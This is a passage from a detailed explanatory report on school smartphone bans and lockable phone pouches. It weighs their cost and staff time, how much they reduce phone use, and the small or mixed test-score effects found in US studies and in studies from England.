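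Replacing lost or damaged pouches may add to the initial cost. Yonkers makes students pay for a lost or ruined pouch, "just like a textbook", as its principal put it. At Glenmount, the Baltimore school, students destroyed pouches and the school paid to replace them. "We were just running through money that we did not have", its principal, Ben Mosley, told the New York Times. He said the staff-run phone locker that replaced the pouches has been "smooth sailing".

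Staff time is probably the bigger expense. *Health economics analysis of restrictive school smartphone policies in secondary schools* (Perry, Goodyear and colleagues, 2026) estimated it as part of SMART Schools, a University of Birmingham study of phone policies in England. The analysis compared 13 schools that did not allow recreational phone use during the day with seven that allowed it at certain times or places. One senior member of staff at each school estimated how many hours colleagues spent on the phone policy in a typical week, including watching for phones, recording incidents, running detentions and talking to parents. The researchers priced those hours using average salaries and divided the annual cost by the number of pupils.

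Restrictive and permissive schools both spent a great deal of time dealing with phones. National Elf Service's *Do school smartphone bans actually save schools money?* puts the totals at about 102 hours a week in the restrictive schools and 108 in the permissive ones, equivalent to 3.1 and 3.3 full-time staff. Teaching staff spent less time on it in the restrictive schools (75 hours a week compared with 94), but non-teaching staff such as receptionists spent more (12 hours compared with half an hour). Lepone (2026), in an article on the study for the website LocalGov, reported that restrictive schools spent less time on monitoring and administration and more on punishing pupils who broke the rule.

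Perry and colleagues estimate that restrictive policies cost £94 less per pupil each year, but this figure deserves little weight. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a saving of £229 to an extra cost of £41, so the study does not rule out that restrictive policies cost more. The staff hours saved also seem too few to explain a £94 saving. Six hours a week over a 39-week school year, in a school of about 1,000 pupils, is roughly 14 minutes per pupil. Even the 19 hours a week that teaching staff saved would be only about 43 minutes per pupil. Most of the £94 therefore probably comes from the statistical adjustment for differences between the schools, which used eight school characteristics for only 20 schools.

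The more useful finding is that a school spends staff time equal to about three full-time posts on phones under either policy, though this too depends on one person's estimate at each school. Victoria Goodyear, who led the SMART Schools study, called any phone policy a "huge drain on a school to enforce". A thousand pouches at $27 each would cost $27,000, so a pouch scheme that freed even one full-time teacher's hours could pay for itself, but the study didn't test this. It left out the price of pouches and lockers, and its restrictive group combined schools that lock phones away with schools that only tell pupils to keep them in their bags.

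### Who supports the rules

Most teachers favour bans. In a survey that Figlio and Özek cite, 83% of members of the National Education Association, the largest US teachers' union, supported banning phones for the whole school day, with exceptions for medical needs and assistive technology. Some teachers support a ban but object to buying pouches. Docter thought it unwise to spend so much on them before trying simpler methods, and Clarice Brazas, a Philadelphia teacher, wanted the money to go to staff who could help students learn self-control. Other teachers are enthusiastic about the pouches. Sari Beth Rosenberg, who teaches history in New York City, expected her students to be angry but found that they seemed relieved.

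Parents and students disagree more sharply. In the Gallup survey, Allcott and colleagues asked both groups about a rule that would keep phones in lockable pouches all day, and scored the answers from −1 for opposition to 1 for support. Parents averaged 0.37 and students −0.35. Even so, students on average expected pouches to slightly improve test scores, relationships between students and mental health, though by much less than parents expected. They may have thought these benefits too small to be worth giving up their phones for the day.

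Students object less to narrower rules. In an autumn 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, more than 40% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 supported banning phones during class. Opposition can also weaken as students experience the rules. Silver and colleagues found that 48% of teenagers said in October 2025 that their school's phone rules made them less happy, but 27% said so the following May. Students who reported weaker enforcement had not shifted their views noticeably more than those whose teachers stayed strict, so weaker enforcement probably doesn't explain the change.

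## How much do bans reduce phone use?

Students can keep using their phones after a school bans them, so a ban's effects depend first on how much it reduces phone use. That reduction is hard to measure because researchers have no complete record of what US students do on their phones at school. They rely instead on location signals, teachers' estimates and students' own accounts.

Two studies found heavy phone use on school days, but their averages don't show how much bans reduce it. HealthDay (2026) reports that a tracking app on the phones of 640 teenagers recorded an average of more than 70 minutes a day during school hours. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a larger study, of 11,382 students aged 10 to 17, found an average of nearly an hour each school day, over 70% of it on social media. Education Research Report (2026) notes that the first study covered only Android phones and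 did not account for changes in school policy between 2022 and 2024.

### The national study of lockable pouches

The best evidence comes from Allcott and colleagues, who used sales records from Yondr, the main supplier of lockable phone pouches. The records cover 4,607 US public schools that bought pouches from 2014 onwards, and show when each school started using them. There is no national register of school phone policies, so the bans would be hard to date without such records.

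Most of these schools adopted pouches recently. For their main analysis, the researchers used only schools that started between the 2022–23 and 2024–25 school years, and dropped those whose starting date was doubtful. This left 1,777 schools with pouches and nearly 43,000 without in the test-score data.

The large number of schools without pouches let the researchers build a comparison group that resembled the adopters, by giving more weight to similar schools. Before weighting, 27% of the schools without pouches were in cities, compared with 58% of those with them. Weighting raised the first figure to 59%. Earlier test scores also matched closely after weighting, which is reassuring because the researchers had not used the scores to set the weights. They then applied difference-in-differences, estimating the effect separately for each year's adopters before averaging the results.

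In a teacher survey, about 23% of the pouch schools reported another major change around the same time, such as a new principal or curriculum. This could distort the results somewhat, but most schools seem to have adopted pouches without making other major changes.

Yondr has an obvious interest in the findings, and it supplied the sales records and helped the researchers. However, the data on phone use, test scores and discipline came from elsewhere, and the researchers do not list Yondr among their funders. They also preregistered the study, publishing their outcome measures and methods before estimating any effects, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards. The study found a near-zero effect on test scores, which is unlikely to be the result a pouch company would want.

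These figures are from the May 2026 version of the study, which the researchers revised in September. Education journalist Barshay (2026) still reports the study's academic result as near zero in *Three studies in a row show teeny-tiny or zero academic gains*.

### Phone pings

Allcott and colleagues first measured phone use through phone pings, the location signals that apps send, mostly while someone is using them. The pings came from Advan Research, which tracks about 35 million US phones through partner apps and websites and uses that sample to estimate how many phones are active in a given place. The researchers had hourly figures for 40,542 schools from January 2019 to January 2026.

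A school's raw count includes neighbours, passers-by and background noise. To remove some of this, the researchers took the count between 10 and 11 in the morning, when most students are in lessons, and calculated for each enrolled student:

net activity = (weekday morning − weekend morning) − (weekday night − weekend night)

The result is higher in middle and high schools than in elementary schools, and higher where teachers report more phone use. This is roughly the pattern that a measure of student phone use should show.

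After schools adopted pouches, net activity fell by about 16% in the first year, 19% in the second and 26% in the third, relative to the comparison schools (0.17, 0.21 and nearly 0.3 log points). Allcott and colleagues describe the third-year fall as roughly 30 percent, which slightly overstates it. The third-year estimate comes only from schools that adopted pouches in 2022–23, so the effect may appear to grow because those schools differ from the others. Activity fell more in high schools than in middle schools.

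Pings probably understate the fall in students' phone use, for three reasons. The count includes the phones of teachers and other adults, which stay out of the pouches. If a third of a school's pings came from adults, a 20% fall in the total would mean a 30% fall among students. Phones that are switched on can also send pings from inside a locked pouch. Finally, Advan scales and smooths its figures, which can flatten real changes.

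Allcott and colleagues therefore treat the figure as a lower bound. It probably is, but pings can also overstate the reduction in phone use. If a student used to leave a phone on in a bag all morning and now turns it off before locking it away, the ping count falls even though the student wasn't using the phone before.

The Harvard-led study by Burland and colleagues found that pouches reduced the number of phones in use at school by roughly 20%. The other study found a similar average fall of about 17% across all the years after adoption. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both studies relied on phone pings, so their estimates probably have the same weaknesses.

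The measured fall was much larger in the Florida district that Figlio and Özek studied, which had only a no-show rule. Pings there dropped by about two thirds, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *School Cell Phone Bans and Student Achievement*. This figure isn't directly comparable with those from the pouch studies, so it doesn't show that telling students to keep phones in their bags works better than locking the phones up. The Florida researchers estimated students' use by comparing normal school days with days when only staff came in, which removed much of the dilution from adults' phones. They also compared the last two months before the ban with the first two months of each of the next two school years. This may exaggerate the fall, because enforcement is often strictest early in the school year and students may use their phones more as the summer holidays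 approach. The two-thirds figure was also a simple before-and-after change, while the pouch studies measured the fall beyond what happened in other schools.

### Teachers' estimates

For their second measure, Allcott and colleagues used a national survey that has collected nearly 108,000 responses from educators since April 2025 and covers roughly half of all US middle and high schools. Teachers whose school had changed its phone policy in the past five years estimated what share of students used phones in class for personal reasons, now and before the change.

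At schools that adopted pouches, teachers' average estimate of phone use in class fell from 61% to 13%, and their estimate of use between classes fell by 53 percentage points. The education news site K-12 Dive reported the in-class drop as an 80% decline, which is correct as a before-and-after figure. But teachers at other schools also reported less phone use, by 25 points in class and 20 points between classes. These averages include schools that had not changed their rules, where the researchers set the change to zero, so the average drop at schools that did change their rules must have been larger.

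If phone use at the pouch schools would have fallen by 25 points without pouches, as it did at the other schools, it would have gone from 61% to 36%. The pouches would then account for the remaining 23-point fall, to 13%. When researchers compare test scores between the two groups, those 23 points are a better measure of the pouches' effect on phone use than the full 48. Fewer than 5% of the other schools in any year switched to measures as strict as pouches (lockers, central collection or a ban on bringing phones to school). Milder measures, such as no-show rules and classroom phone holders, probably explain most of the decline at those schools.

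Teachers may overstate the fall in phone use, since those relieved by the new policy may remember earlier use as worse than it was. A stricter rule also gives students more reason to hide their phones, so some of the reported decline could be phone use that teachers no longer see. The pouch schools in the survey were less urban and in richer neighbourhoods than pouch schools in general.

School staff in the study by Burland and colleagues estimated that pouches cut the share of students misusing phones in class by only 28 percentage points, compared with earlier years when their schools had no ban. One would expect a larger fall than the other study's 48 points, since most schools in that study already had a no-show rule. The surveys asked different questions, so the gap is weak evidence, but it is a reason to doubt that 48 points is typical.

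### What students report

Students report much more phone use than the teachers' 13% suggests. *How School Cell Phone Policy Strictness Shapes Student Phone Use* (Diliberti, Cantor and McBain, 2026) used a nationally representative survey of middle and high school students. Even under the strictest rules, half of students said they checked their phones in class at least once a day, and about one in six said they did so more than five times. Under the most lenient rules, roughly eight in ten checked at least once and about a third did so frequently, according to RAND's announcement of the study, *Stricter Cell Phone Policies Associated with Reductions in Student Phone Use* (2026).

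These figures conflict less with the teachers' estimates than they seem to. A teacher sees students for one lesson, while students were reporting on a whole day. If 13% of students used a phone in each of six lessons, and the group was random each time, 57% would have used one at least once by the end of the day. In practice the same students probably do it repeatedly, which would lower that figure. But a teacher can still honestly report that few students use phones in a school where a large share do so at some point in the day. A quick look at the time also counts as checking a phone, though it distracts much less than watching videos.

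Students' age partly explains the gap in phone use between strict and lenient schools. According to Youth Policy Lab's *First-of-its-kind national educator survey reveals both promise and peril*, about nine in ten elementary and middle schools in a national sample had bell-to-bell bans, compared with five in ten high schools. Younger students also comply more. RAND reports that under the strictest rules, about 20% of seventh graders checked their phones in class, compared with about 80% of high school seniors. That 60-point difference is twice the difference between the strictest and most lenient schools. The same rule is therefore likely to work less well for 18-year-olds than for 12-year-olds.

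Younger students do not always comply either. *Preliminary study shows many NC middle schoolers flout phone bans* (Jallow, 2026) describes a survey of 2,299 students at 22 North Carolina middle schools. Every school required students to store their phones, but many students used them anyway.

Phone use can also rise again after restrictions begin. USC Center for Applied Research in Education's *UAS CARE Cell phone policy results* (2026) explains that the first round of the survey by Silver and colleagues took place in autumn 2025, soon after more than 30 states had adopted restrictions. In that round, 28% of teenagers said they used their phones in core classes. By the following May, 42% said so. The rise was smallest under the strictest rules. Many of the same teenagers said their teachers had relaxed enforcement since the autumn, which is a plausible cause, although teenagers may also have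 become more willing to admit to breaking a familiar rule.

This rise could be consistent with the phone pings, which showed no rebound in the years after schools adopted pouches. Few students have pouches, and most of the teenagers were describing rules that depend more on teachers' vigilance. The ping data are also averages over most of a school year, so they would not show compliance falling between autumn and spring if it fell every year.

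### Evasion and substitution

Fifty-six percent of students told RAND that they had tried at least one way around their school's phone rules. The most common methods are keeping the phone in a pocket when it is supposed to be put elsewhere, hiding it in a hoodie or under their hair, and using a smartwatch instead. "The more rules you enforce, the sneakier people get," a student said in a report by LAist, a Los Angeles news site, on the city's all-day ban.

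The survey's findings on enforcement suggest otherwise, though the student may be right about some schools. Among students who called their teachers very strict, 17% kept their phones in their pockets against the rules, compared with 50% of those who called their teachers only a little strict. Strictness may explain the difference, but students who want to use their phones may also be more likely to call a teacher lax, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

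School laptops are the most likely substitute for a banned phone, because they offer many of the same websites and students are supposed to have them open. Angela Duckworth, a psychologist who worked on the pouch study, told Youth Policy Lab that teachers estimate a third of their students use laptops in class for personal reasons such as texting or social media. She added that the share did not seem to depend on the school's phone policy.

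That last detail does not support the idea that phone bans simply push students onto laptops. If they did, laptop misuse should be higher in schools with stricter phone rules. But those schools might also supervise laptops more closely, which would hide the effect. To measure substitution properly, researchers would need to record laptop activity in the same schools before and after a ban. The teachers' estimate shows more clearly that a phone ban leaves a large source of distraction in the classroom.

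Some substitutes for phones need no device. Brian Jacob, another of the pouch study's researchers, suggested that students may talk, pass notes or daydream instead, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Lockable phone pouches in schools improve student well-being over time* (2026). Students' ratings of their own attention in class did not improve after schools adopted pouches, which fits this explanation. This evidence is weak, though, because Allcott and colleagues found signs that attention was already trending differently in the two groups of schools before the pouches arrived.

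### Which rules change behaviour most

Rules that put phones out of reach seem to reduce use more than rules that tell students to leave them alone, according to staff who spoke to Burland and colleagues. Phones in Focus, a research project, surveyed more than 20,000 educators and found less phone use in class where rules were stricter, K-12 Dive reported. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Study*, nearly half of the schools in that survey had a no-show rule, which was less effective than stricter rules.

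The evidence for this ranking is mostly teachers' impressions, and schools that choose strict storage may also enforce their rules better. The ranking is still plausible, because a student under a no-show rule has to resist a phone in a pocket all day, while a locked phone takes some effort to reach. None of these findings shows that pouches work better than a well-run phone locker, so a school that already collects phones has little reason to switch to pouches.

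Extending a ban from lessons to the whole day mostly reduces phone use outside lessons. In the autumn 2025 survey, Saavedra, Rapaport and Silver (2026), in *Survey*, found that about a quarter of teenagers used phones in core classes whether their school had a bell-to-bell ban or restricted phones only in lessons. The bell-to-bell bans roughly halved phone use at lunch and between classes. A school worried about filming or isolation at lunch has a good reason to choose a bell-to-bell ban, but the longer hours appear to do little for attention in lessons.

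Even an imperfect ban can reduce phone use. *The Educational Impacts of School Phone Bans*, by Lichand, Moreno-Louzada and colleagues, reports that use fell substantially in Rio de Janeiro, even though schools applied the rules unevenly. Classroom restrictions in Chile had a more modest effect. In the United States, enforcement matters even in schools with the strictest rules. Diliberti and colleagues found that students in those schools checked their phones less when they thought their teachers enforced the rules strictly. A school that buys pouches and then stops checking them may therefore get less for its money than one that buys a cheap plastic caddy and has teachers who insist that students use it.

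## Do phone bans raise test scores in the United States?

Bans reduce phone use in American schools, though by less than the rules require. Their effect on learning is harder to establish. Three large US studies have measured test scores after a ban, and their estimates of the average gain range from zero to about one percentile point.

### A no-show rule in one Florida district

Figlio and Özek studied a district where every school banned phones at the start of the 2023–24 school year. Because no school was left without a ban, they compared schools where students had used their phones a lot before the ban with schools where students had used them little. A ban should change less in a school where few students were on their phones to begin with.

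The researchers ranked the schools by students' phone pings in the two months before the ban and compared the top third (about 74,000 students) with the bottom third (about 61,000). Florida tests students three times a year, so they had three rounds of scores from the year before the ban and six from the two years after it. They averaged each student's reading and maths results and expressed them as national percentiles.

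In the first year of the ban, scores rose 0.3 percentile points more in schools with heavy phone use than in the others, which could easily be chance. In the second year, the difference was 0.6 points, or about 0.017 SD (95% confidence interval roughly 0.1 to 1.2 points). On that year's spring test alone, it was 1.1 points, or about 0.03 SD. Florida uses the spring test to rate schools and to help decide which students move up a grade, so students and teachers probably take it more seriously than the year's other two tests.

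The second-year gain was 0.9 of a point in middle and high schools and 0.5 in elementary schools, where the estimate was not statistically significant. Boys gained 0.8 of a point and girls 0.5. Only the boys' gain was statistically significant, but chance could explain the difference between boys and girls.

This design may understate the ban's effect, because the comparison schools had the ban too. Suppose the ban raised scores by 1.5 points in schools with heavy phone use and by 0.9 points in schools with light use. The estimate would be the difference, 0.6 points, although the average student gained at least 0.9. If the ban had helped every school equally, the estimate would be zero. Figlio and Özek therefore suggest treating their figures as a lower bound.

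These estimates are a lower bound only if scores in the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. The researchers had just one year of comparable scores from before the ban to check this, because Florida introduced a new test in 2022–23. The schools with heavy phone use also started about three percentile points behind and included fewer elementary schools, so they could have been recovering from the pandemic at a different pace. The results were similar when the researchers ranked elementary schools separately from middle and high schools, which makes the mix of schools a less likely explanation. However, the margins of error may be too narrow because the researchers treat a school's results in one testing period as independent of its results in the next.

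*Can Banning Cellphones Save Student Learning?* (Figlio and Özek, 2026), a shorter account for general readers, reports a much larger gain in the same district, with average scores about 3.5 percentile points higher at the end of the ban's second year than just before it began. Part of this district-wide change may be the ban's effect on all schools, which the comparison behind the 1.1-point estimate can't detect. But scores may also have risen because teachers were getting used to a new test and students were still catching up after the pandemic. The 1.1-point estimate is much better evidence of what the ban did.

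### Lockable pouches and school averages

Allcott and colleagues compared schools that adopted lockable pouches with similar schools that did not. Because American states set their own tests, the researchers had to combine results from different exams. For grades 6 to 8, they used average scores from the 22 states that publish them and estimates from a Stanford University archive for other states. For high schools, they gathered results from course exams, exit exams and college entrance tests in 26 states, which together have 64% of the country's high school students. They then compared each school's results with those of others in the same state and year.

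Over the first three years after schools adopted pouches, the average effect on test scores was close to zero. The estimate is precise enough to rule out an average gain of more than about 0.008 standard deviations, or 0.3 of a percentile point. This makes the result more informative than a finding of no effect from a small study, which may have missed a real effect.

Test scores rose by roughly 0.024 SD in high schools, mostly in maths. That is about 0.9 of a percentile point, and a fifth of what students gain from having a more effective teacher. Middle school scores generally fell by about half as much. These effects roughly cancel out overall because the data included about twice as many middle schools with pouches (1,341) as high schools (656).

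Allcott and colleagues suggest that younger students have less self-control and may be more likely to replace their phones with other disruptive behaviour. Middle schools also had less to gain. Their phone activity fell less than high schools' did, and only 33% of middle school teachers had called phone distraction a major problem, compared with 72% of high school teachers. These explanations are plausible but untested. The researchers also advise more caution about subgroup results than about the overall average, because a study that estimates many effects will produce some striking ones by chance.

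The high school figure is about the same as Florida's 0.9 of a point for middle and high schools, but the two results cover different subjects and grades, so they support each other less than the similar numbers suggest. Figlio and Özek used maths scores only for grades 3 to 6, because many older students take separate exams in subjects such as algebra. Their figure for middle and high schools therefore depends mostly on reading scores, while the national gain was mainly in maths. The Florida figure also includes middle schools, where the national estimate is negative.

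The comparison schools usually restricted phones too, so the near-zero average doesn't show that phones do no harm in lessons. Teachers' estimates suggest that pouches account for only about 23 points of the 48-point fall in phone use in class at the schools that adopted them. If scores rise in proportion to the fall in phone use, the full 48-point fall could raise them by up to about 0.017 SD, which is twice the limit of 0.008 but still only 0.6 of a percentile point. The main results also held when Allcott and colleagues kept only comparison schools that reported no recent change in their phone policy, though the estimates became less precise. It is therefore unlikely that the study missed a large benefit because the comparison schools had milder rules.

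### The growth of individual students

Burland and colleagues, including the Harvard economist Thomas Kane, had individual scores from students across the country on the same test, which neither of the other studies had. The test is MAP Growth, which schools buy from the testing organisation NWEA and typically give more than once a year to track students' progress. The data cover 3.3 million students in 4,600 schools from 2021–22 to 2025–26. According to NPR's *Do school cellphone bans work?* (2026), 844 of those schools used pouches.

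The researchers measured how much each student's score rose between autumn and spring, taking the starting score into account. They compared the change in this growth at schools that adopted phone pouches with the change at similar schools that did not. A school's average can fall simply because a weaker group of students has arrived. Measuring growth from each student's own starting score removes much of this noise, so the researchers could detect smaller effects.

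After a school adopted pouches, its students' scores grew by about 0.01 SD more each year in both reading and maths. Barshay reports the exact figure for the two subjects combined as 0.0087 SD, or about 0.3 of a percentile point. Growth in the two groups of schools had followed similar trends before adoption. The extra growth appeared in the first year and continued for up to three years. There were some signs that it increased over time, but too few schools had used pouches long enough to be confident of this.

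Students who began the year behind did not gain more than others. But the pouches seemed to reduce the number of students whose reading scores fell sharply during the year, regardless of their starting level. Burland and colleagues suggest that some easily distracted students are less likely to "have a bad year" when their phones are out of reach.

The same researchers also compared growth in states with and without bans in 2025–26. Reading growth was 0.015 SD higher in states with bell-to-bell bans, and maths growth was 0.019 SD higher in states with instructional-time bans. These figures are less reliable than the pouch results because growth was already following different trends in the states that passed bans. There is also no obvious reason why extending a ban to lunch would move its benefit from maths to reading. Both estimates are larger than the effect of pouches, even though many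 state laws let students keep their phones in a bag.

The main results of the three studies look like this when converted to the same units:

| Study | What the researchers compared | Result | In SD | In percentile points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figlio and Özek | Schools with heavy and light phone use, all under one ban | Second year, all tests | 0.017 | 0.6 |
| | | Second year, spring test | 0.03 | 1.1 |
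| Allcott and colleagues | Average scores of schools with and without pouches | All schools | Near 0, at most 0.008 | Near 0, at most 0.3 |
| | | High schools, mainly maths | 0.024 | 0.9 |
| | | Middle schools | About −0.012 | About −0.4 |
| Burland and colleagues | Growth of students in schools with and without pouches | Extra growth per year | 0.0087 | 0.3 |

### Do the two national studies agree?

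The two pouch studies appear to conflict if students keep what they gain each year. One found an effect near zero and the other an effect only slightly above it, but they measured different things. Allcott and colleagues estimated how far pouches changed the level of a school's scores, while Burland and colleagues estimated how much pouches added to a year's growth. If the gains last, three years of extra growth should leave students nearly 0.03 SD ahead, which is more than three times the largest average effect consistent with Allcott and colleagues' results.

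The gap narrows after accounting for how long students had spent in a school with pouches. In the third year of pouches at a middle school with grades 6 to 8, sixth graders have had them for only one year, seventh graders for two and eighth graders for three. Unless their previous schools also used pouches, students there have had them for two years on average, so the school's average score should be about 0.017 SD higher, not 0.03. The overall result from Allcott and colleagues also combines first, second and third years. The largest group of schools in their main analysis adopted pouches in 2024–25, the last year of test scores, and so contributed only first-year results. If the Harvard-led team is right that the gains accumulate, Allcott and colleagues should have found an average gain between 0.009 and 0.017 SD, probably nearer 0.009.

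That is still slightly above the limit of 0.008 SD, but neither number is exact. Kane told NPR that the Harvard-led result was statistically significant, which means that chance alone is unlikely to have produced it, though the true effect could be higher or lower than 0.0087 SD. The limit in the other study assumes that 20% of the variance in scores lies between schools. If the true share were 25%, the same data would give a limit of about 0.009 SD. The two studies therefore hardly conflict on the effect of a single year with pouches.

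They differ more on whether the effect builds up. Allcott and colleagues found average effects consistently close to zero over the first three years. Burland and colleagues found extra growth in each year, but growth between autumn and spring doesn't show what happens over the summer. With a gain of 0.01 SD a year, students' lead each spring could follow either of these patterns:

| | Spring of year 1 | Spring of year 2 | Spring of year 3 |
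|---|---|---|---|
| Students keep each year's gain | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Students lose the gain every summer | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In both rows, students gain an extra 0.01 SD between each autumn and the following spring. These gains accumulate over the years only in the first row, which fits the other study less well. Students' autumn scores in later years would help to distinguish the two patterns, because under the first, students would return from the summer already ahead.

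Differences in the data may account for some of the remaining gap. NPR describes the study by Allcott and colleagues as having a much larger sample of schools, but its test-score analysis had 1,777 schools with pouches, about twice as many as the Harvard-led study's 844. The Harvard-led study covered grades 3 to 10. The study by Allcott and colleagues left out elementary schools but included college entrance tests, which many students take in grade 11. It also had results from 2025–26, when many more schools adopted pouches. The schools in the Harvard-led study had all chosen to buy the same test, so they may differ from American schools in general.

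The conflicting results are hardest to explain for middle schools. Allcott and colleagues found small losses in middle schools and gains in high schools. *Strict Cell Phone Bans Restore 1–2 Weeks of Student Learning Each Year*, the announcement of a study by Harvard's Center for Education Policy Research, reports no significant differences in effect between elementary, middle and high schools. Two good studies therefore give different answers on whether pouches would help 12-year-olds, though both suggest that any effect would be very small.

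For a school adopting pouches now, the most reasonable estimate is a first-year gain between zero and 0.01 SD. The evidence for a larger gain in later years is weaker because it depends on a few early adopters, and the study with more pouch schools found no sign of one.

### Is a gain of 0.01 SD worth having?

Researchers who broadly accept these numbers still disagree about how to interpret them. Barshay, an education research columnist for the Hechinger Report, calls the gains "teeny-tiny". She learned in graduate school that even a tenth of a standard deviation is quite small, and the Harvard-led estimate is less than a tenth of that. She also criticises other news reports for presenting the result as evidence of real progress.

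Kane and colleagues describe the same gain as one to two weeks of extra learning a year, or two minutes in every hour of class. The conversion is fair, but it depends on how much students normally learn. Burland and colleagues equate the fall of 0.28 to 0.30 SD in eighth graders' national test scores between 2013 and 2024 with about one school year of learning. At that rate, 0.0087 SD is about one week of a 36-week school year, the lower end of Kane and colleagues' range. The gain sounds larger in weeks than in SD mainly because 13- and 14-year-olds improve so little in a year relative to the spread of scores.

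Kane's main argument is about cost. A pouch costs roughly $25, he told Barshay, while tutoring that raises scores by much more can cost thousands of dollars per student. Taken at face value, the comparison strongly favours pouches. To match $25 pouches dollar for dollar, a $2,000 tutoring programme would have to raise scores by about 0.7 SD, or roughly 26 percentile points for a student at the median. Very few programmes come close. Kane also pointed out to NPR that paying teachers for an extra week or two of lessons would cost far more than $25 per student.

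However, the price of a pouch excludes the staff time needed to check and unlock it. Suppose a school of 1,000 students needs one additional employee for this, at $60,000 a year. The cost rises from $25 to $85 per student, and pouches then raise scores no more per dollar than a $2,000 tutoring programme that raises them by 0.2 SD. These staffing and tutoring figures are invented, and a school might instead save staff time if teachers no longer had to confront students about phones. But they show that the comparison depends much more on staff time than on the price of the pouch.

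The argument also depends on the gain being real. If the true effect is zero, as the estimate from Allcott and colleagues suggests, pouches have no academic return at any price. Even a very good return on a small sum doesn't make pouches a replacement for tutoring. Each student needs only one pouch, so spending another $2,000 on pouches can't help a student who is a year behind. Pouches are a sensible purchase on academic grounds if they are a cheap addition to a school's other work and the school can run them without much extra labour.

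Kane and his co-author Douglas Staiger, an economist at Dartmouth College, also argue that small gains can accumulate just as small losses did. Kane compares the decline in scores since 2013 to a slow leak and says that strict bans "seem to plug about half" of it. If students gained 0.0087 SD in each of the seven years from grade 6 to grade 12 and kept those gains, they would finish about 0.06 SD ahead, or a little over two percentile points. That would be worthwhile for an inexpensive rule that reaches everyone, but nobody has observed such a pattern for longer than three years.

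Brian Jacob, who worked on the other national study, told NPR that the new result is encouraging and could matter if it lasts. His co-author Thomas Dee hopes the gains will add up but won't assume they will, because he considers the estimates "small, sensitive" and they cover only a few years. Dee's caution seems right, particularly since his own study could have detected some accumulation and did not.

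The claim that phones account for half the decline in scores is also narrower than some headlines suggest. Before the pandemic, eighth graders' scores were falling by 0.016 SD a year in reading and 0.010 SD in maths, so 0.0087 SD is at least half of a typical year's decline in that period. But the Center for Education Policy Research introduces its findings by saying that phone use in school may account for half of the historical loss, which it puts at a full year of learning since 2013. That share is too high. If phones lowered scores by 0.01 SD a year, they would lower them by 0.09 SD over the nine years from kindergarten to eighth grade, less than a third of the total loss of 0.28 to 0.30 SD. Even that calculation assumes that children carry phones from kindergarten, which most don't.

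A small gain from removing phones is weak evidence about what caused a decline in test scores over more than a decade. Phones could have done more damage than pouches undo, since students with pouches still use phones. But Burland and colleagues note that other researchers blame the growing use of educational software and weaker pressure on schools to raise test scores. NPR also cites the school funding cuts that followed the recession of the late 2000s.

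### Why might the gains be so small?

The average gain is small partly because it includes students who would not have used their phones in class anyway, whom a ban cannot directly help. If pouches stop 23 in every 100 students from using a phone in lessons, as the teachers' estimates suggest, and nobody else benefits, then an average gain of 0.0087 SD across all students means an average of nearly 0.04 SD for those 23, or about 1.4 percentile points. That is still small, but a teacher might notice it in a few students. The fall in the number of students with large reading losses is consistent with a gain concentrated among some students.

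Students switching from phones to other devices may also be part of the explanation. Dee told ABC News that other devices at school could still be distracting students, and Prinstein and Evans consider non-academic use of school laptops and tablets part of the same problem as phones.

Weak enforcement is another possible explanation. Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University, told ABC News that a school with a ban does not necessarily enforce it. Weak enforcement probably explains less of the pouch results, because both national studies found that phone use fell after schools adopted pouches. It matters more for studies of state laws, because a study that counts every school in a state as having a ban will include many where students still use their phones freely.

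A ban can also have drawbacks that offset its benefits. Enforcement takes up teachers' time and may strain their relationships with students, as Allcott and colleagues point out. Teachers who had used phones for class polls or online exercises have to find another way to run them. These problems should shrink as a school gets used to the rule, which would fit the Florida results, where scores did not clearly improve until the second year. This explanation fits the Harvard-led results less well, because the gains there began in the first year.

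Matthew Gentzkow, another of the researchers on the pouch study, raises the possibility in Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *National study of school cellphone bans shows benefits are not immediate* that students may learn things the tests don't measure. Students who talk more at lunch or concentrate for longer on a novel might benefit in ways that a maths or reading test would miss. Even if this is true, it doesn't support the claim that bans raise test scores, and supporters of bans would need other evidence of these other benefits.

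The explanation with the widest implications is that most of the harm happens outside school. Dee suggested to ABC News that phone use outside school may be harming children's development. If so, a ban that applies only at school would leave most of the problem in place. Figlio similarly told Barshay that students could be "cutting corners on their studying" or staying up late and sleeping less. Locking away a phone will not help a tired and unprepared student learn much more.

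Nobody has tested this explanation well, because the companies that know how much time students spend on their platforms have not linked that information to school results. A recent legal settlement may soon make a better test possible. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to limit minors' access outside school hours and to share data on students' use of social media. The Center for Education Policy Research wants states to start measuring that use before the limits take effect, and to press other platforms to adopt similar limits. Otherwise students could move from Instagram to TikTok in the evening, and researchers would still be unable to tell whether they had cut back or only switched.

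## What have phone bans done in other countries?

Results vary more across studies from other countries than across the American ones. Researchers estimated that bans raised test scores by 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations in England, Spain and Rio de Janeiro, more than any average effect in the American studies, but found no gain in Sweden or Chile. In Norway, only girls clearly did better. The bans also ranged from requiring phones to be silent in lessons to requiring students to leave them at home.

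### Bans that schools chose

For several years the only quantitative evaluation of school phone bans was Beland and Murphy's *Ill Communication* (2016), a study of English secondary schools. In 2013 the two economists asked schools in Birmingham, Leicester, London and Manchester what phone rules they had used since 2000. They counted a rule as a ban if pupils had to leave their phones at home or hand them in at the start of the day. They compared pupils' results in GCSEs, the national exams at age 16, before and after each school's ban, adjusting for each pupil's scores at age 11.

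*Ill Communication* (Beland and Murphy, 2015), a working paper on schools in England, estimates that exam results rose by 0.064 standard deviations (SD), or 2.4 percentile points, after a phone ban. Most of the gain went to weaker pupils. The fifth with the lowest scores at age 11 gained 0.14 SD and the next fifth 0.10 SD, while the top fifth's results did not change. The share of pupils with at least five GCSEs at grade C or above, including English and maths, rose by two percentage points from a base of 38%. Results did not rise significantly in schools where head teachers rated pupils' compliance as low. Scores at age 14 didn't rise significantly either, perhaps because fewer pupils of that age owned phones.

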